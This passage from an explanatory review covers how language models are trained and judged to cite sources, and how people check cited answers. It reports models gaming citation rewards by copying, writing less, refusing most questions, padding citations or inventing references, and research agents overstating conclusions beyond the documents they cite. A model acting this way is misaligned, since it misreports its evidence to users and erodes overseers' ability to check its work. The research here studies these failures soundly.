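
With the plain reward, the model almost stopped writing. With the penalty for copying, it refused most questions instead. Both behaviors also inflate citation scores in evaluations, but here the model learned them in training, though no developer intended it.

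Copying is sometimes fine. The first sentence of P2, for example, is a good answer for someone who wants only Spurrier's birth year. Copying does more harm on ASQA because its ambiguous questions need several facts, and the trained model left many of them out, as the last column of the table shows.

Pham and colleagues propose giving a model credit only for sentences that are in its own words, add something to the question, and are supported by the passages. They also compare individual sentences instead of whole answers, so a copied sentence doesn't benefit from appearing in an otherwise good answer. They tested four models on five datasets. In the median case, errors among the models' own sentences fell by 38%, and the number of supported sentences they wrote rose by 46%. Two language models that compared whole answers rated them about the same as answers from models without this training,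 so the method seems to improve reliability without making answers better overall.

The judge's instructions can make the problem worse. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which trains deep research agents, tells its judge to choose "fully supported" when most of the information in a statement comes from the cited text and the two are "almost identical." This favors copying the source, and because only "most" of the information has to match, a statement with a wrong year could still be rated "fully supported." The support score makes up 60% of the citation reward, and the other 40% is for correct structure, which a model could earn with well-formed citations to the wrong text.

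### Rewarding the source that an author chose

Scientific papers contain millions of citations chosen by people, so a program can hide one and reward a model for finding it. In *ATTRICITE*, Choi, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The model receives a passage with one citation missing, searches the Semantic Scholar index for up to five steps, and selects a paper. It earns a reward of 1 if it selects the paper the author cited and 0 otherwise.

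After training on only 350 passages from 2024, the model found the right paper for 59.8% of 299 test passages from 2025, compared with 49.4% before. Choi and colleagues separate the two skills involved:

accuracy = share of searches that found the paper × share of those in which the model selected it

Training raised the score from 0.494 (0.586 × 0.842) to 0.598 (0.681 × 0.877). Most of the gain came from better searching, the first factor in each product. Accuracy also rose from 42.9% to 54.1% on 143 biomedical passages, although the model had trained only on computer science. However, Gemma 4 31B, a much larger model without this training, scored 72.0% on the main test.

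The reward is easy to compute, and a model can't easily raise it by copying or by writing less. But it treats the author's choice of citation as correct. The model gets no reward for choosing a different paper that supports the claim equally well, and full reward for repeating the author's citation of a paper that doesn't support it. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that someone still has to check support separately, so the increase to 59.8% shows that the model got better at finding sources, not that more of its claims have evidence.

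Other systems compare citations with marked evidence. Jin and colleagues, for example, reward copying from supporting facts. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) uses a judge to count how many pieces of reference evidence a search agent's citations cover and to lower the score for redundant or irrelevant citations. This penalty discourages the agent from citing everything, but someone has to prepare the reference evidence first.

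### Removing the cited text or keeping it alone

Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, calculate a reward from the model's own probabilities, without a judge or reference citations. If a citation is necessary, removing its text should make the statement less likely. If it is sufficient, the statement should remain likely when the cited text is all the model has. Let r be the statement, C the full set of documents, and E the cited sentences. The two parts of the reward are

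drop = log p(r | C) − log p(r | C without E)

hold = log p(r | E) − log p(r | C)

Added together, they give

reward = log p(r | E) − log p(r | C without E)

Suppose the model gives "He was born in 1945" a probability of 0.8 with all the passages, 0.1 without the first sentence of P2, and 0.72 with that sentence alone. The drop is log(0.8/0.1), or 2.08, and the hold is log(0.72/0.8), or −0.11. The reward for citing that sentence is the sum of the two, 1.97.

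Chuang and colleagues started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that could already write citations. The model proposed up to ten sets of citations for each statement, and the program kept the set with the highest reward. They then trained the model to prefer these citations to its original ones. On LongBench-Cite, where GPT-4o judges support, citation F1 rose from 73.8 to 77.5 with selection alone and to 77.9 with training alone. Using selection again after training raised it to 79.1. The correctness of the trained model's answers hardly changed.

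The model could also exploit this reward by citing more text instead of better text, because the selected citations tended to be slightly longer. Without a countermeasure, citation F1 on HotpotQA fell from 64.1 to 60.5, and the average citation grew from 84 to 153 tokens. Adding random nearby sentences to the shorter, rejected citations fixed this, because length no longer indicated which set was better. F1 then rose to 71.5.

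SelfCite comes closest to rewarding citation faithfulness, but it can still go wrong. As with ContextCite, P2 gets little credit if the model could also have written 1945 from memory. If the model misreads P1 and concludes that Spurrier's first season was 2004, removing P1 could sharply lower the probability of that claim. The reward would then favor citing P1, even though P1 contradicts the claim. Chuang and colleagues also measured success by whether citations supported the claims, so their results don't show how much more often the model cited text it had used.

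Search agents can learn from a similar test. *Contextual Information Policy Optimization for Search Agents* (2026) bases part of the reward on a test that hides evidence from the model. The choice of what to hide matters. When the researchers hid random text of the same length instead, the trained agent came to depend on useful evidence hardly more than on irrelevant text.

### Rewarding each step of a search

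An agent that answers a multi-hop question correctly may have guessed or skipped part of the question. Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*, reward the steps as well as the answer. A language model first breaks the question into statements with blanks. For the Gamecocks question, these would be "[person] coached the 2007 South Carolina Gamecocks" and "[person] was born in [year]." A statement counts if

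- the agent's final response fills in its blanks,
- the cited pages support the completed statement, and
- other supported statements connect it to the final answer, if it doesn't contain the answer itself.

The reward combines these steps with the final answer:

reward = 0.7 × A + 0.3 × A × S

Here A is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. S is the share of statements that count, divided by the highest share among the agent's attempts at that question. A correct answer with no evidence earns 0.7, while a wrong answer earns nothing however well the agent cites it. An agent that answers 1945 and supports one of the two statements earns 0.85 if another attempt supports both.

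The table gives the percentage of correct answers for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 agent on four sets of difficult search questions, with a limit of 128,000 tokens per question.

| Training | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH | xbench-DeepSearch | GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples only | 20.5 | 24.7 | 54.3 | 50.8 |
| Reward for correct answers | 18.9 | 26.1 | 52.0 | 51.1 |
| Reward for correct answers and cited steps | 24.8 | 33.3 | 57.7 | 56.3 |

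Rewarding cited steps improved accuracy by 5 to 7 points over rewarding answers alone. With half as much room, the gain was only 2 to 4 points. In this case, better evidence didn't reduce accuracy, probably because the agent received feedback on the intermediate facts it needed. But these scores don't measure the citations in the finished responses. The judge also checks each statement against all the cited pages together, so an agent can put a citation beside the wrong sentence without losing reward.

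A separate citation reward may improve answers less. In *DR Tulu* (2025), a deep research agent averaged 60.6 across four benchmarks when the second half of its training included a citation reward and 61.2 when it didn't. Most of its improvement came from rewards for meeting criteria specific to each question.

### Inventing references when there are no passages

A reward for answers that look well sourced could also encourage a model to make up sources. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) tested this in a preregistered study, with the hypotheses and analysis fixed before the models answered any questions. Without search or passages, the models answered 900 questions about US court cases, academic research and medicine. A third of the questions had no correct citation.

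The main analysis covered three base models, trained only to continue text, and nine versions trained further to follow instructions and produce preferred answers. The figures are the percentage of answers with at least one invented citation.

| Prompt | Base models | Post-trained models |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 15.8% | 39.5% |
| A request for at least two citations | 2.5% | 68.9% |
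| A request for a similarly long answer | – | 47.1% |

The request for a long answer shows that length alone doesn't explain the rise to 68.9%. Some of the rise comes from answers having more citations, and so more chances to include a false one. Holding the number of citations constant shrank the difference between base and post-trained models but didn't remove it.

Base models often ignored the request and cited nothing, which counts as inventing nothing, so the fall from 15.8% to 2.5% doesn't mean that they were more careful. For a fourth base model, Qwen2.5-72B, which Naboulsi added later, the figure rose from 47.8% to 71.7%.

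The study also doesn't prove that rewards caused the inventions. Most of the increase appeared after training on worked examples, before the models learned from preferences or rewards. Naboulsi had predicted that the increase would be greatest for real but obscure sources, but it wasn't. A simpler explanation is that post-trained models follow instructions to cite even when they can't remember a suitable source. Naboulsi did show that a carelessly designed reward could favor invented citations. A simple classifier that used features such as the number of citations, but not whether the sources existed, preferred post-trained answers 86% of the time. This preference almost disappeared when both answers had the same number of citations.

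These rates don't apply to answers written from supplied passages. In the Gamecocks example, the only valid markers are P1, P2 and P3, so a program can reject P4 without looking anything up. *Progressive Training for Explainable Citation-Grounded Dialogue* (2026) includes this check in its reward, which has a penalty of 10 for a marker that matches no passage and 5 for a wrong citation.

But a model inclined to always cite something could still cite P3 for a claim that no passage supports. Naboulsi's experiment can't measure how often this happens, though it may be the greater risk once sources are available. Jeong's audit of models that search biomedical databases found far more citations to real papers that didn't support the claim than invented identifiers.

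## What a traceable answer lets a person check

People can rarely observe how a language model arrives at an answer, but they can check its evidence. The case for using cited answers to oversee models makes five assumptions:

- Each citation leads to the evidence.
- A checker can tell whether the evidence supports the claim.
- Someone actually checks.
- The evidence is sound and fairly chosen.
- The plan and supporting facts show how the model reached its answer.

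All five have to hold. Perfect citations achieve nothing if nobody opens them, and careful checking achieves little if the sources are wrong.

### From the citation to the evidence

Invented links are no longer the main problem for systems that search. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) asked a small OpenAI model 651 questions, 13 times each. All 22,315 web addresses the model cited came from its search results. In Jeong's audit of biomedical citations, fewer than 1% had invented identifiers.

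A genuine link can still be hard to use because the page may have changed or disappeared, or the relevant sentence may be buried in a long document. The model may also not have read the document it cites. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) traced how two models wrote 65 research reports each. GPT-5.6 Luna opened 19% of the 496 documents it cited, and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2% of 1,458. Luna worked mostly from search snippets with a median length of 585 characters. A reader who opens one of these citations may see far more of the source than the model did, including qualifications that the model missed.

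People can check an answer reasonably well once they have the right text. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had participants judge short answers about three articles on wildlife conservation. About 30% of the answers were deliberately wrong. Some participants had the full article, while others had only the three paragraphs whose words best matched the answer. Those with only the paragraphs checked faster and judged about as accurately, although the full article may be better for complex answers. Slobodkin and colleagues' shorter citations also made checking faster.

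Some of the errors in this experiment were easy to recognize, such as placing a Scottish study in Canada. Real citations often support only part of a claim, and even trained raters disagree about these cases.

### How often people look

People rarely open the sources cited in Google's AI Overviews. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) recorded the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025 for *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*. On pages with an Overview, people clicked a cited source in about 1% of visits and an ordinary search result in 8%. On pages without one, they clicked an ordinary result in 15% of visits. The 1% may be slightly too low, because the researchers counted only the first three sources and collected the Overviews in April, by which time some sources could have changed.

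People may also click less on these pages because Overviews tend to appear for different kinds of searches. To rule this out, Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, ran a field experiment that randomly assigned 770 people to see either normal Google results or results from which a browser extension had removed the Overviews. The extension moved the other results up to fill the gap, and over 95% of participants noticed no change or weren't sure.

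The researchers then compared searches where an Overview was triggered but hidden with searches where it was shown. People made 0.61 clicks to outside websites per search when the Overview was hidden and 0.38 when it was visible, a drop of 38%. The share of searches without any such click rose from 54% to 72%. In a later analysis, the researchers found a 39.8% drop in clicks.

These figures count all visits to websites, not only those made to check an answer. Someone who wanted Steve Spurrier's birth year once had to open a page to find it, and an Overview makes that visit unnecessary. But the visit also showed the reader the source, and citations seem to replace few of those visits. Agarwal and Sen later reported that citations inside Overviews drew about 8% of all clicks. If that share applies to searches with a visible Overview, that is about three citation clicks per hundred searches.

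People look at cited sources more often when they have a reason to care about accuracy, but still in a minority of cases. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to evaluate the accuracy of answers from nine chat systems. The students looked at ChatGPT's references most, but hovered over only about 22% of them and clicked about 12%. They rated their satisfaction with most of the systems above 4 out of 5. In a larger experiment, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions along with a model's answers. When the answers included links, participants clicked at least one link in 22% to 28% of cases.

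People who check an answer don't always check it well. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), 87% of participants used a fact-checking tool at least once, but some accepted a single agreeing source as proof, and others asked the same chatbot whether its answer was right.

An answer takes more work to check when it cites more sources. According to *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), ChatGPT cites an average of about 15 sources per response and Gemini about 7. If one of 15 citations is bad, a reader who checks three at random has a 20% chance of finding it.

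A mistake can be caught even if only a few readers check the sources. If 10,000 people see the same answer and 1% open a source, 100 people could find the mistake. The other readers benefit only if someone reports it and the company corrects it. A research report written for one person may have no other readers to check it.

### What citations do to trust

A citation can make an answer easier to check, but it can also make the answer look already checked. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a research review, treats these as separate effects, and experiments have found both.

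Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed AI-written search answers to a representative sample of 4,927 US adults. Adding references raised trust in the answers and willingness to share them, and broken or invented references had the same effect as valid ones. However, the increase was statistically significant for only three of the nine topics, including inflation policy but not vaccines. References also led people to click more and spend longer on the results, so they encouraged some checking as well as trust.

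In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot their own questions and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Each answer had zero, one or five citations. Some participants got citations to relevant web pages, while others got pages from earlier participants' questions. Citations raised trust overall, but five raised it no more than one did.

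Hovering over a citation displayed its web address, but participants did this in only 9.8% of cited answers. According to the paper's abstract, citations raised trust even when they were random, but the results are less clear. Random citations earned less trust than relevant ones, and when participants had looked at them, the answers scored 7.55, about the same as the 7.73 for answers without citations. This suggests that a quick look can remove the trust that random citations add. It may also be why the bad references did less harm here than in Li and Aral's experiment, since an address from an unrelated question is easier to recognize as wrong than an invented one, which can look plausible.

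Kim and colleagues provide better evidence that sources help, because they measured whether people accepted wrong answers, not just how much people trusted the answers. They varied whether an answer was correct, whether it had links, and whether it had an explanation of up to 180 words. The table gives the percentage of cases in which participants agreed with the model.

| What came with the answer | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
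|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Without explanations, adding sources made people more likely to accept correct answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. Explanations made them more likely to accept both. People with sources still accepted more than two-thirds of the wrong answers, even though all the links were real and relevant and most of the information in them was accurate. That rate isn't typical, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) describes an earlier study in which checking sources similarly improved people's judgment of when to rely on a model but didn't stop them from relying on it too much.

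Readers probably won't learn to distrust a bad system just by using it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed reasoning questions with a model that was always right or always wrong and gave no citations. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to trust the accurate model 67% of the time and the inaccurate one 21%. Without this feedback, the inaccurate model persuaded them 48% of the time and the accurate one 38%. A citation could give readers some of the missing feedback, but only if they open it.

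### When every citation is accurate

An answer can pass every support check and still mislead. The simplest cause is a false source, such as a version of P2 that misprints Spurrier's birth year. A one-sided selection of facts is harder to notice. Suppose a user asks how successful Spurrier was at South Carolina, and the model replies, "In 2007, his team won six games and lost six (P1)." P1 fully supports this, but his teams won 11 games in each of the 2011, 2012 and 2013 seasons. A reader who checks only P1 will think his record was worse than it was.

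The document an answer cites can also contain evidence against it. In an example from Singha Roy and colleagues, a research report concluded that generating images as a series of tokens looked more promising than an approach centered on Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator. One of its sources was the paper on Emu3, a token-based model. In that paper, Emu3 beat a version of Stable Diffusion in human evaluations but scored lower on an automatic test called GenEval. Citing only the first result would be accurate but would leave out evidence the reader needs.

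Singha Roy and colleagues use "smoothing" to mean stating a conclusion more firmly or broadly than the cited documents support. They measure it by having a language model extract the main conclusions from a report. One agent then searches all the cited documents for evidence in favor of each conclusion, and another searches them for limits and contradictions. A judge compares the conclusion with both sets of evidence and scores it from 1 (no smoothing) to 5. A score of 3 or more means the conclusion is materially overstated.

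They tested seven systems on four sets of research questions. For every system and every set, at least 22% of the conclusions scored 3 or more. The share was 25% to 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 45% to 54% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 85% to 93% for Gemini Deep Research. These figures may be too high, because when the judge flagged a conclusion as materially overstated, a human rater agreed only 62% of the time. However, the two human raters gave the same score to just 58% of conclusions, so there is no firm standard to compare the judge with.

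The models seem to overstate their conclusions partly because they read so little of what they cite. Singha Roy and colleagues had Luna and Sonnet 5 write their reports again with the full text of the documents they had originally cited, with instructions to match each conclusion to its evidence, or with both. The table shows the percentage of conclusions that were materially overstated.

| Version | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
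|---|---|---|
| Original report | 29% | 61% |
| Instructions only | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents only | 23% | 51% |
| Both | 12% | 25% |

Each change helped somewhat, but combining them worked much better. This is presumably because a model can't include a qualification it wasn't given, and may omit one it was given unless instructed to include it.

This method can't detect a one-sided choice of documents, because it checks only the documents the report cites. Singha Roy and colleagues mention two earlier studies relevant to this problem. In one, deep research agents gave one-sided answers to debate questions. In the other, a single misleading document was enough to produce false conclusions in the final report.

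There is also some evidence that systems choose good sources. Xu and colleagues found that the websites cited in Google's AI Overviews had higher credibility ratings than those on the first page of ordinary results. But 29.8% of the cited websites didn't appear on that first page, so a reader can't easily tell why Google's system chose them. A source's credibility was also largely unrelated to whether the Overview reported it correctly, so a reader has to check both.

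### What plans, facts and citations expose

Each part of a planned, cited answer helps a reader find a different kind of mistake.

| Part | Mistake it can expose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | A missing or altered sub-question | Step 1 asks who coaches the Gamecocks now, not who coached them in 2007. |
| Supporting fact | A misreading | The fact copied from P1 describes 2007 as Spurrier's third season, but the answer gives 2004 as his first. |
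| Citation | An unsupported sentence | The answer gives 1960 as Spurrier's birth year and cites P2, which gives 1945. |

None of these parts shows what the search left out. Suppose a biography gives Spurrier's birth year as 1944, but the search ranks it eleventh and the system keeps only the top ten passages. The plan, the supporting facts and the citations would look the same as if the biography didn't exist. If the system displayed every passage it retrieved, including those it didn't cite, a reader could find a contrary passage the model ignored, but not one the search never returned. Citations alone reveal even less. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) warns against treating them as a full record of the search, since the pages a model visits can differ from those it cites.

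The displayed parts may or may not show how the model reached its answer, depending on how the system uses them. If a program sends each sub-question to the search engine, we know without testing the model that the plan determined which passages came back. Supporting facts and citations may not reflect how the model reached its answer. In tests by Abbas and colleagues, models took most of their claims from the passages, but they usually cited a passage even for claims that came from memory.

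### People and models as checkers

A second model can do much of the checking that people don't get around to. The documents Luna cited total about 117,000 tokens, or roughly 88,000 words, which would take a person about six hours to read at 240 words a minute. A model can compare every sentence of a report with all of that text.

People and models have different weaknesses when checking an answer against its sources. People skip sources, overlook facts in the middle of a passage and fill gaps from their own knowledge. Models have overlooked changed numbers and accepted citations that people rejected, and two models may make the same mistakes. If the same model writes and checks the answer, an error it learned in training could affect both steps.

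A model's explanation of the evidence can make people worse at checking answers. Irons and colleagues gave a third group of participants a model's explanation of each answer instead of text from the article. These participants worked quickly and felt confident, but they accepted more of the answers and caught fewer errors. The prompt had told the model to justify each answer even when it was wrong, though some explanations disputed the answer anyway. The result therefore shows a risk of explanations written to defend an answer, and a model with neutral instructions might do less harm.

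It may work better for a model to find the relevant passages and a person to judge them. The participants who received paragraphs from the article were fast and accurate. The agents that Singha Roy and colleagues used to measure smoothing could supply such passages, including those that count against a conclusion. The evidence the agents collected was about a tenth as long as the cited documents for Luna and a fifth as long for Sonnet 5. When the models revised their reports using only this evidence, quality scores rose by 4.4 points for Luna and 12.0 for Sonnet 5, compared with 4.1 and 9.7 using the full documents. The researchers didn't test whether the evidence also helps people.

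Neither kind of checker can find missing evidence by rereading the documents an answer already cites. For the question about Spurrier's success, someone would have to run a new search for his other seasons at South Carolina. A model could do this too, if it were told to look for evidence against the answer and not just check its citations.
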